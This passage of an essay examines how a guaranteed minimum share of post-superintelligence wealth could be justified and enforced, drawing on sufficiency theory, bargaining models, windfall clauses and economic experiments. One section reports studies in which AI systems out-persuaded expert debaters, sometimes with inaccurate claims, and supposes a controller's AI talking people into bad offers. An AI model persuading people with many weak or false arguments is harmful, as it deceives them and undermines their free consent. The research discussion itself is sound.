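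People also differ in how much they could lose by refusing an offer. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A floor that only had to improve on life without superintelligence would therefore promise the least to the people who are worst off. For example, one more year would be enough to meet it for a dying patient, but a healthy 20-year-old would need many decades.

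### What counts as enough?

The sufficiency view avoids these comparisons by focusing on whether each person has enough. Its best-known modern defender is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who set it out in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that he thought people have enough when they can be reasonably content, which may take different amounts for different people. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Inequality*, a review of his later book, describes the goal as a life that a person could reasonably regard as satisfying. Reasonableness matters because someone could be content without good reason, for example if a super-persuader talked them into loving a bare cell.

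Frankfurt's standard is difficult to write into a floor, because no single amount applies to everyone. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) offers a more general threshold. Crisp imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off, and argues that above some level of welfare the spectator has nothing left to feel compassion about. In his Beverly Hills example, someone can give fine wine to rich people or to even richer people. The merely rich are worse off, but compassion gives no reason to favour them. The example challenges prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003) points out that the example also threatens egalitarianism, and tries to answer it.

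Casal (2024) notes in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* that Crisp sets the threshold at 80 years of high-quality life. By that standard, the baby's offer is acceptable, and a controller that reserved lives of 1,400 years for itself would not owe anyone else a share of that time.

That is hard to accept, and Bostrom explains why. He considers the view that a human life, like a cup, can be full, and that years beyond about 70 add little. He suspects this seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If medicine could restore people's youth, the years after 80 could be as good as the years before. What seems enough today may therefore seem too little when much more is possible.

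Paula Casal made a more general objection in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007). She distinguished two claims, which Farrelly summarises in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007). The positive thesis is that it's important for people to live above some threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further demands about distribution, such as equality, are irrelevant. Casal accepts that thresholds matter but argues that they can't replace concern for equality or for the worse off.

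Under the controller's offer, paying everyone $40,000 in year 25 would leave 99.6% of world output. The controller could spread that remainder across the world or give it all to one family, and everyone would have enough either way. Someone who accepts the negative thesis would have no objection to the family getting the whole remainder. But the case for a floor needs only the positive thesis, so Casal's objection doesn't apply to it.

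Later defenders of sufficiency have given up the strong negative thesis. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012) argues that once people have enough, the reasons to benefit them further change in kind but need not disappear. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* proposes two thresholds, one fixed and one that depends on relative fairness. This is close to guaranteeing each person a fixed sum or a share of output, whichever is larger.

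If the threshold is demanding, some people may be impossible to lift above it. If benefits to others didn't count until every incurable patient had reached 80 in good health, medicine might use up all the world's resources and still fail. Casal therefore prefers to speak of giving everyone adequate protection.

### Rawls's rule

John Rawls's difference principle is more demanding than a floor. It favours whichever arrangement makes the worst-off people as well off as possible, so a controller that followed it could not stop at $40,000, or any other fixed amount, while it could still give them more.

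Rawls argued that people would choose this rule if they didn't know their own place in society. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average instead. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tested both predictions in 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

The students first read about four rules and worked through sample problems. The next table shows the incomes of the top and bottom classes from one of these problems. Its averages assume that all five income classes are the same size.

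| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | Highest average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 between top and bottom |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | Highest possible minimum (Rawls's rule) |

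Rawls's rule requires moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 because the poorest class would gain $1,000, even though the average would fall by $3,000 and the top income by $10,000.

In the basic version, the students had to pass a test on the rules. They then made practice choices, drew slips that assigned them to an income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. Next, each group discussed which rule to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If the group agreed unanimously, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted its rule and assigned each student to a class at random. If the group didn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. In another version, the students' incomes depended on correcting spelling mistakes in difficult academic prose, a task they knew nothing about when they chose the rule.

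Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about 63 (78%) chose the highest average subject to a floor, ten chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose Rawls's rule. The pattern was similar in communist Poland, in the United States under Ronald Reagan and in Manitoba under a socialist provincial government. Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut the discussions short.

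The transcripts show that the students didn't want anyone to starve, but they also wanted hard work to pay, and many hoped to become rich. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare their choice to insurance, citing the philosopher R. M. Hare. People insure their houses because a fire would be a calamity, but they don't devote their whole lives to making the worst outcome as good as possible.

The experiments support having a floor more strongly than they support a high one. The North American groups set theirs at about $11,000 on average, a little above a poverty line of $10,000, while the Polish groups averaged almost $20,000. A common argument against a higher floor was that it would weaken the incentive to work. That argument would be much weaker if machines did nearly all the work, so the same students might choose a much higher floor for a world with superintelligence. Two groups in Maryland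 tied their floors to average income, so the floors would rise automatically as average income rose.

The students were playing for a few dollars, and people might be more cautious when choosing for the rest of their lives. The students also didn't know where they would end up, whereas a controller would already know its own place. The results are therefore evidence of what people consider fair, not of what a controller would offer.

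### When a wonderful life may be too little

Zach Stein-Perlman described a bargain called "Earthly Utopia" in an Effective Altruism Forum post now marked "No longer endorsed". Under it, human civilisation lasts on Earth for 10 billion years, and almost everyone has a better life than anyone has had until now, with freedom, learning, deep relationships and profound joy. In return, humanity may never use resources outside the solar system.

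This bargain would leave humanity better off than it is today, and almost certainly better off than it would be without superintelligence. It would provide more than enough for a good life, but humanity would use only one of the at least 10¹⁸ stars it could reach. Stein-Perlman expected almost any group of people to accept. He thought wiser versions of the same people would more likely regard the bargain as the greatest catastrophe ever, because an astronomical number of wonderful planets might be astronomically better than one.

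Nobody on Earth would have to feel this as a loss, since the main losers would be people who could have lived elsewhere and now never will. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create happy people is bad at all. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible has a very strong reason to refuse the bargain, but someone who counts only the interests of people who already exist has little reason to refuse it.

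In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes a case similar to Stein-Perlman's. He argues that going from today's world to a common-sense utopia might be a very small improvement compared with going from there to the best futures. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse imagine such a utopia as 100 billion happy people who live in peace and do almost anything they want without harming others. In their utopia, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

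A common-sense utopia might fall short partly because of its size. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion reachable galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, and a common-sense utopia around one star would achieve far less.

The other reason is that a good society could have a serious flaw that its members don't notice. For example, they might own digital workers who deserve rights, or engineer themselves to be blissful but incapable of independence. Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, so one low score can remove most of the value. If a society scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth, its average score is 0.74, but the product is only about 0.066. If all five factors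 are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average product is 1/32, or about 3%.

Both reasons rest on disputed assumptions. If value grows in proportion to resources, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this view can seem fanatical. Many people would take that as a reason to think that value has an upper limit and that one wonderful solar system could come close to it.

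Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that most views with a limit are still very demanding. If good and bad things count separately and each has its own limit, then on one natural model, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for something bad could prevent a future from reaching half its potential. They find a view that avoids this result by weighing good and bad together, but consider it implausible. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, however, describes views more attached to present human values as "not totally doomed" and adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren.

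The model also assumes that the factors multiply, but nobody knows whether they do or how many there are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth 10⁻²⁰ times as much as a near-best one. If the factors were added instead, the flawed society would reach 74% of the maximum rather than 7%. The model shows that a single flaw might ruin a good future, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

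The flaw in "Earthly Utopia" is that it gives up the rest of the universe forever. A floor could avoid this without guaranteeing galaxies for everyone. It could guarantee the same lives on Earth and leave the rest of the universe undecided, as long as accepting the minimum didn't cancel anyone's claim to more.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes something similar for society as a whole. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he defines viatopia as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares this society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep options open.

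The idea is an alternative to two familiar approaches. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it, but such designs have usually looked terrible to later generations. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks this is inadequate when many huge problems arrive at once, because it gives people no way to decide which to put first. It might also lead them to put quick gains, such as earlier cures, ahead of safety and wisdom.

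MacAskill's provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, open options, and debates that better arguments tend to win. A society with these advantages might find a very good future even if few such futures exist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to powered flight, where very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed to build them.

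In a note, MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society could meet that condition while some of its members went hungry, so it would still need a floor. The condition is also much harder to check than an income or a death rate, because it requires an estimate of how good the entire future will be.

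A person who depends on a guarantee wants it to be permanent, but permanent guarantees leave later generations with fewer choices. A guaranteed income of $40,000 would limit those choices only a little if society could raise it later, so it could be permanent even if the rules for dividing space were temporary, as Forethought prefers.

One reader objected that people can't agree on anything important, so expecting them to steer towards an excellent future is itself utopian. Another asked whether a safe superintelligence would be much better at answering these questions. It might be, but people would still need the freedom to hear its answers, doubt them and change course.

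### Who is covered?

So far, the floor has applied to people alive now. They have the clearest claim because the transition puts their lives at risk, and Bostrom counts only their interests in his models of timing. But a guarantee that covered only them would leave children born later unprotected.

The floor is easier to extend to later generations than many other principles. Casal explains that if there could be more than a billion future people for each person alive now, adding up everyone's interests might require enormous sacrifices from people today. A duty to leave each future person enough is more limited, though it could still demand a lot if the number of future people were unlimited. If a fixed share of all resources were set aside for the floor, each person would get less as the population grew, while guaranteeing everyone a fixed amount would require ever more resources.

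Casal contrasts two versions of sufficiency for the long term. On the conservative version, people may use nature as they like provided everyone, now and later, has enough. On the conservationist version, once everyone has enough, people lose their best justification for further damaging the environment and other species. Casal is writing about Earth, but her distinction also matters for space. A conservationist might leave most galaxies untouched after meeting everyone's needs, while someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would see that as an almost total waste.

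Animals can't use an income or a vote, so their minimum would have to consist of protections, such as freedom from cruel treatment and a place to live. Crisp considers extending compassion to them, since his threshold concerns how well a life goes, whatever the species. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that farming makes tens of billions of animals live in misery each year, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A future that met every human minimum but kept this kind of farming would be unacceptable to anyone who gives animals' suffering much weight.

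AI systems would need a minimum too if they have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Nobody knows whether they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if people treat digital beings as ordinary software, those beings might lead much worse lives than they could have had, and their owners might shut them down in enormous numbers. The two also warn that if every digital being got a vote, their faster-growing population could soon control society.

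Copying would cause the same trouble for payments. If a single AI doubled its numbers every month, its copies would outnumber humans in under three years. If each copy were entitled to $40,000 a year, whoever made the copies could claim most of the money meant for humans. A floor for AI systems would therefore have to limit copying or guarantee something other than income, such as protection from suffering.

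## Does stating a minimum in advance change what people are offered?

Writing down a minimum is useful only if it changes what a controller offers or what people accept. If the controller cares only about its own share, bargaining theory suggests that a stated minimum helps only under narrow conditions and can do harm. Experiments with people are more encouraging, but in some of them the minimum also became the most anyone could expect.

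### Dividing 100 units

In the 1950s, the mathematician John Nash worked out a standard prediction for how two sides will divide something. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. If two sides are dividing 100 units, the disagreement point might be *d* for the controller and nothing for the public. The predicted split then maximises (*c* − *d*) × *p*, where *c* is the controller's share and *p* is the public's. When each side values every unit the same, they share equally whatever the deal adds.

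Suppose the controller would get 20 units without a deal, because it still depends on workers, customers and power stations that other people run. A deal adds 80 units, split equally, so the controller gets 60 and the public gets 40. Later, the controller's machines can do almost everything, and it would get 99 units without a deal. A deal then adds only one unit, so the controller gets 99.5 and the public gets 0.5.

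In both cases the public's minimum acceptable offer is close to zero. But suppose the public sets a floor of 10 units and everybody turns down anything less.

| What the controller would get alone | Split without a floor (controller, public) | Split with a floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 85 | 92.5, 7.5 | 90, 10 |
| 99 | 99.5, 0.5 | No deal: 99, 0 |

The floor helps the public only in the middle row. In the first row it changes nothing, because the public would get more than 10 anyway. In the last row, the controller would keep 90 units if it accepted the floor but can have 99 alone, so it refuses, and the public loses even the half unit it would have received without a floor.

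Without a floor, the public gets (100 − *d*)/2. A floor of *m* raises that amount only if *m* is more than (100 − *d*)/2 and at most 100 − *d*. A floor of 10 helps only when *d*, the amount the controller would get alone, is between 80 and 90 units. A floor of 30 helps over a wider range, from 40 to 70, but stops working at a lower value of *d*. Both floors work only if the controller loses something when the public refuses.

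The example favors the public by assuming that billions of people can refuse together, even though each of them would be tempted to take the half unit. But it also assumes that the controller has no goodwill. A controller with 99 units and a little concern for others might hand over 10 of them without needing anyone's agreement, and it could then use a stated floor to decide how much to give.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

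If the controller's position improves during the transition, the same demand becomes weaker every year, which is a reason to make it early. Two other reasons are that people who don't yet know who will win have a selfish motive to share, and that a pledge to share a windfall costs little while the windfall is improbable.

Sharing might also make the race safer. Under a windfall clause, companies pledge to share part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this clause to a model of technology races that Bostrom and two colleagues published in 2016.

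Each company in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, so at 0.4 it considers losing the race 40% as bad.

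When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between them. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Suppose the winner must give away a fraction *τ* of the prize, and the companies consider this donation only *k* times as bad as a disaster. Losing matters less, because part of the prize goes to causes the losers also value. Enmity shrinks to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τk*), and the leader can be more careful. The next table applies these formulas with *k* = 0.2.

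| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by promising to give away almost two-thirds of what it wins, because it is then certain to survive and enjoy a smaller prize instead of probably losing a larger one. But the pledge has to be large to have this benefit. At the rates O'Keefe and colleagues used as an illustration, a company whose profit was 5% of world output would give away 16% of that profit, which barely reduces the risk.

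Bova and colleagues also consider companies that sign before they know who is ahead. In their standard case, with two companies, pledging the whole prize removes the danger completely. Both companies expect to gain from this if they consider giving the money away at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. They would accept a more distasteful donation if the race were more dangerous, for example because more companies had joined it.

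These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, a disaster hits all the companies equally and destroys everything they could have won. There is a single winner, no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and each company knows how risky its own choices are. A company that wrongly thought its system was safe would see no reason to spend more on safety. Every company must also sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once all competitors have joined. The companies must also trust the winner to pay, even though it may be powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

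In the model, a leader far enough ahead to be perfectly safe and still win refuses to sign the pledge because it has nothing to gain. It is in the same position as the controller who would get 99 units alone. Even a leader that benefits from an early pledge would prefer a weaker pledge once it knew the size of its lead. The model also covers only how much the winner gives away. All the money could go to good causes without guaranteeing anything to a particular person.

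### Talking people into less

Another reason to decide early is that people might later be persuaded to settle for less. In 2016, Bostrom and colleagues could only imagine a super-persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since compared AI systems with some of the most persuasive people they could recruit, in four experiments with 6,923 participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

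In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
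| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

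The AI seems to have beaten the coached debaters by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters forced it to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. A controller's AI could therefore persuade people to accept a bad offer by giving them many weak arguments.

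But most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The first figure differs slightly from the one in the table because only some participants replied. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

A temporary change of mind can have lasting effects if the decision is permanent. If an AI talked someone into selling their rights to space, they could not buy them back at the same price after reconsidering months later. But the fact that the persuasion faded supports a waiting period, or a right to withdraw consent, at least as strongly as it supports writing down a minimum early. The argument for a minimum depends on people being harder to persuade once they have written down what they would accept,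 and the experiments did not test this. They also concerned ordinary policy questions, and the participants had volunteered to chat with strangers for pay.

The results also suggest that the chance to draft a minimum free of such influence is disappearing, or is already partly gone, because anyone who drafts one with a chatbot's help is already talking to something more persuasive than a champion debater.

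### Announcing a minimum when refusal has a cost

The experiments closest to Nash's example use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, divide €12 in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Nash's rule would give the proposer €7 and the responder €5.

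In the ordinary version, responders chose the smallest offer they would accept, but proposers made their offers without seeing it. In another version, responders announced their minimum first, and the computer held them to it. Selfish proposers should offer almost nothing in the ordinary version, because responders are better off accepting a small amount than getting nothing. Responders who can commit first should instead demand €10, leaving proposers with the €2 they would have had anyway.

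The students didn't go that far. Proposers did take the larger share of the money in the ordinary version. When responders could announce a binding minimum, they set it much higher than the hidden minimums, but mostly around an equal split. It averaged about €6.40 across this version and a third one, in which proposers could also commit. No responder demanded the full €10. By the late rounds, nearly every pair reached a deal in the versions with commitment, while players in the ordinary version still lost money to rejected offers.

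This experiment is good evidence that announcing a minimum can help both sides, if the minimum is binding and the proposer loses a lot when an offer is refused. A proposer who ignored the announcement lost up to €10 of the €12. If the €12 were scaled up to 100 units, the proposer would get about 17 without a deal, so the experiment resembles the start of the transition rather than its end. Nobody can bind billions of people to refuse a bad offer the way the computer bound the students.

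A non-binding minimum can backfire. In Rankin's *Communication in ultimatum games* (2003), responders could request an amount but weren't bound by it. Larger requests tended to bring larger offers, but overall, the requests lowered offers, increased rejections and left both sides with less money on average. So the public could lose by stating a minimum, even while its refusal would still matter somewhat, if the other side takes the number as a provocation or a bluff.

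### Asking when refusal is impossible

A controller who doesn't need anyone's consent is more like the dictator in a dictator game, where the other player has no veto. In *Voice Matters in a Dictator Game*, Yamamori, Kato and colleagues (2004) let recipients at the University of Tokyo state the smallest part of 1,000 yen they were willing to receive, or say nothing. Each dictator wrote down in advance what they would give in response to every possible request.

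Requests had a large effect on what dictators gave. The median dictator gave nothing when the recipient said nothing, and exactly the amount requested when the recipient asked for 100, 200, 300 or 400 yen. Offers were highest for requests around half the money and fell when recipients asked for more. The standard theories predict that a request won't matter, because it changes nobody's options. Even theories in which people care about fairness or about others' intentions predict this.

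The 39 dictators whose answers were complete fell into three groups. Nine gave little or nothing whatever the recipient asked for. Sixteen tended to match requests up to half the money and to punish recipients who asked for more by giving them less. The other 14 also tended to match requests up to half, but kept giving about half when recipients asked for more.

This is the best evidence that a floor could influence a controller who has nothing to fear. It also shows the limits of the bargaining example, in which a demand is worthless without a threat behind it. Most of these dictators seem to have used the request to decide how generous to be. But it didn't work on the nine who gave little or nothing, and with a single controller, the outcome depends on whether that person would respond to a request.

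The experiment was small, and the dictators were students from one economics course. They filled in answers to every possible request side by side, which may have made them feel that they were supposed to respond to the differences. Each dictator also faced a request from only one classmate, whereas a controller would hear thousands of conflicting demands and could pick the one that was easiest to meet.

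### Minimum wages and what people think they are owed

A floor might also change what people consider fair, and so what they will accept. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder tested this in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages* (2006), using an artificial labour market with 240 students in Zurich. In each period, every firm offered a wage to three workers, and each worker stated the lowest wage they would accept. Workers who turned down an offer earned nothing that period, and the firm lost the revenue they would have produced.

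In half of the sessions, the students first played 15 periods without a minimum wage and then 15 with a minimum of 220 points. Before the minimum, firms paid 188 points on average, and only 9% of the wages that workers demanded were 220 or more. Afterwards, 49% of the demands were higher than 220, so many workers had begun to reject a wage that few had demanded before. Firms responded by paying 238 on average, and 93% of the wages they paid were above the minimum.

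The other sessions began with the minimum wage and then removed it. Wages fell to 213, still well above the 188 that firms paid in the sessions where students had not yet experienced a minimum. Falk and colleagues suggest that people who have received a high wage come to feel entitled to it.

In this experiment, the minimum led firms to pay more than it required. The lasting effect is also encouraging for setting a floor early, since people might still expect that much after the floor had lost its legal force. But the effect was only shown to last for 15 rounds in a two-hour session. The firms also raised wages because they needed workers. Falk and colleagues calculate that paying more than 220 was most profitable, given what the workers demanded. If a controller's machines did all the work, people could feel just as entitled, but the controller would lose nothing by offering them less.

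### When the minimum becomes the normal offer

Critics of the floor worry that a controller will treat the minimum as all it has to give. The Tokyo experiment partly supports them. The median dictator who gave 100 yen to someone who asked for 100 would have given 400 to someone who asked for 400, so a recipient who stated a low minimum lost most of what was available. Still, recipients who made a low request got more than those who made none.

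Falk and colleagues found something similar in two extra sessions, where they replaced the binding minimum wage with a recommended minimum of 220 points that firms could ignore. The average wage workers demanded rose from 115 to 154, and the average wage firms paid rose from 175 to 206. But almost no worker demanded more than 220, whereas about half of the demands had been above that number under the binding minimum. A public floor that no court can enforce is more like the recommended minimum, so it might raise people's expectations up to the stated amount and no further.

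Setting a low minimum might even reduce offers. In *Other-Regarding Preferences*, Halevy and Peters (2013) ran ultimatum games in which proposers had to offer at least a small amount. Offers were lower than in games without a minimum, and responders accepted low offers more often. In a separate version with a minimum very close to zero, the results fitted their prediction that low offers would be rarer than with no minimum. They argue that responders care about what kind of person the proposer is, and that a minimum changes what a low offer reveals about that. They warn that a minimum wage might therefore push wages down. Falk and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps partly because their minimum was above most existing wages. A floor set at bare survival might be such a small share of a vast economy that it is closer to the near-zero minimum, so these experiments don't show that it would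 lower offers.

The best-known example outside the laboratory concerns a legal maximum rather than a minimum. In the 1980s, many American states limited the interest rates that credit card companies could charge. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) asked whether companies used these limits to keep rates high without discussing them with each other. If every lender expects its rivals to charge the legal maximum, each can charge it too without losing customers. The limit then serves as a focal point, also called a Schelling point.

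A company may charge the legal maximum because it would charge even more if the law allowed, so Knittel and Stango had to separate these cases from collusion. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that well over half of the card issuers in their sample charged exactly their state's maximum. Their statistical model indicates that a significant number did so even though the limit wasn't holding them back, so a rule meant to protect borrowers had helped lenders agree on a high price. The practice was common in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the separate state markets merged into a national one.

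A floor could cause the same problem in reverse. If a document said that AI companies must give the public at least 5% of their stock, each company could give exactly 5%, confident that its rivals would give no more. Altman's suggestion that every leading AI company match OpenAI's possible 5% stake shows how easily one number could become an industry standard. But this problem arises only when there are several givers who would otherwise compete to be generous. A single controller has no rivals to coordinate with, so the credit card evidence hardly applies once someone has won.

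The evidence for focal points is also mixed. After earlier experiments had failed to show that price ceilings help sellers collude, Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, designed laboratory markets to make this effect as likely as possible. Sellers still colluded no more often with a ceiling than without one. Companies that deal with each other for years may be better at using a ceiling to collude than experimental subjects, but the result makes it less certain that the ceilings caused what Knittel and Stango observed.

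People can also drift towards a stated minimum without coordinating. Keys and Wang (2016), in *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, studied data covering a quarter of the American market for general-purpose credit cards and found that 29% of accounts regularly paid the minimum or close to it. Some of these customers couldn't afford more. To find out how many could have paid more, Keys and Wang looked at what happened when card companies changed the formula for the minimum. Between 9% and 20% of all accounts responded more strongly than a shortage of cash could explain, which suggests that the stated minimum itself influenced what those customers paid.

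Credit card payments resemble a lone controller's decision more closely than interest rate limits do, because each cardholder decides alone how much to pay. They suggest that a minimum can become the normal payment for a sizeable minority, but not for most people. Cardholders also have a reason to pay more than the minimum, because it saves them interest, while a controller who gives more may get only gratitude in return.

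In November 1991, members of Congress proposed a national limit on credit card interest rates that was low enough to force rates down. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, found that lenders lowered their rates after the threat, especially the larger and more politically visible companies. A stated limit had a different effect when lenders risked something worse by ignoring it. AI companies are in a similar position while governments can still tax and regulate them.

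### Keeping a floor from turning into a ceiling

One remedy is to state the floor as a share of the economy, so that it rises with growth even if a controller never gives more than the minimum. The pledge in the race model is also a share of the prize. If the prize were large enough, a fixed sum would be trivial by comparison, and losing would be nearly as bad as it is without a pledge.

The share people ask for can still become the most they get. If controllers behave like the Tokyo dictators, one who would have agreed to give each person a tenth of an equal share might give exactly the thousandth that KH asked for. Asking for so little makes sense if the main danger is a controller who refuses to give up much, but is a mistake if the main danger is a generous controller who gives only what people request. Nobody knows in advance which kind there will be, but the Tokyo results suggest that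 asking for a substantial share, up to about half, doesn't offend most people who are willing to give at all.

Another remedy is to revise the floor on a schedule, such as every ten years. The credit card data give some reason to expect this to work, because customers anchored to the minimum changed their payments when the minimum changed. But each revision reopens the bargain. Suppose the public settles for 40 units when the controller would get only 20 alone. If they renegotiate when the controller would get 99 alone, Nash's rule predicts that the public's share will fall to half a unit. The leader described by Bova and colleagues wants a weaker pledge once it knows it is ahead, so it would welcome renegotiation.

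Revisions should therefore only be able to raise the floor, or should follow a formula that nobody has to renegotiate. The two student groups in Maryland used a simple formula when they tied their floors to average income. Companies will be slower to sign a promise that can only grow, so an upward-only rule may be harder to get agreed. It would also need an exception for years when output falls and the payer may be unable to afford the old amount.

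The easiest remedy is to state in the document that the minimum is necessary but not sufficient, so that meeting it doesn't settle what people are owed. Critics could then quote that statement to a controller who claimed to have done enough. It could also preserve people's further legal claims, if accepting the minimum would otherwise count as giving them up.

Wording is probably the weakest of the three ways to change behaviour, though, because people often treat a stated minimum as the amount to ask for or give. In Zurich, Falk and colleagues presented the guideline as a lower limit on wages, and workers still almost never asked for more. In Tokyo, recipients stated the least they would accept, and most dictators who responded to the request gave exactly that.

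Giving a controller a second number to aim at might work better. People could state in a document that less than 10% of output for the public is unacceptable and that 40% would be fair. The higher figure would then draw some attention away from the lower one, and a controller who paid 10% could not claim to have done what people asked. This is a guess, because the experiments described here all used a single number. A controller might still choose the smaller figure.

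## What would make a controller keep the promise?

Rulers and employers have usually had selfish reasons to provide for people, because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A controller might need none of them. Its goodwill could be enough, but generosity varies greatly between people, so a floor would be safer if the controller also had another reason to provide it.

### Why rulers have looked after people

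*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains why states and companies invest in ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can remove whoever is in charge by voting or revolting. A state that relies on income tax gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. Technology companies have offered free meals and laundry to attract programmers they needed.

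Weapons also affect how widely power is shared. Bronze was scarce, so when the best weapons were bronze, a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population. Mass infantry then replaced the charioteers, power spread, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine take this example from a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues, who argue that states can't freely choose how to treat their people, because their choices have to survive competition with other states. A new technology could therefore make people worse off if it gave an advantage to states that neglect them.

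Drago and Laine think AI will be such a technology. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then replace one layer of employees after another. Governments would collect less income tax and rely more on taxing AI companies, so they would gain little from educating anyone. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentives to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

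Laine first made part of the argument in an essay on capital after AGI. States have become kinder over the past few centuries for three reasons: moral and political ideas changed, societies became rich enough to help, and states gained from having free, educated and prosperous citizens. AI would make societies richer still, affect moral and political ideas in ways that are hard to predict, and remove what states gain from having such citizens. The argument shows that welfare would lose one of its supports, not that it would disappear.

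### States that live on oil

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need a skilled population to tax.

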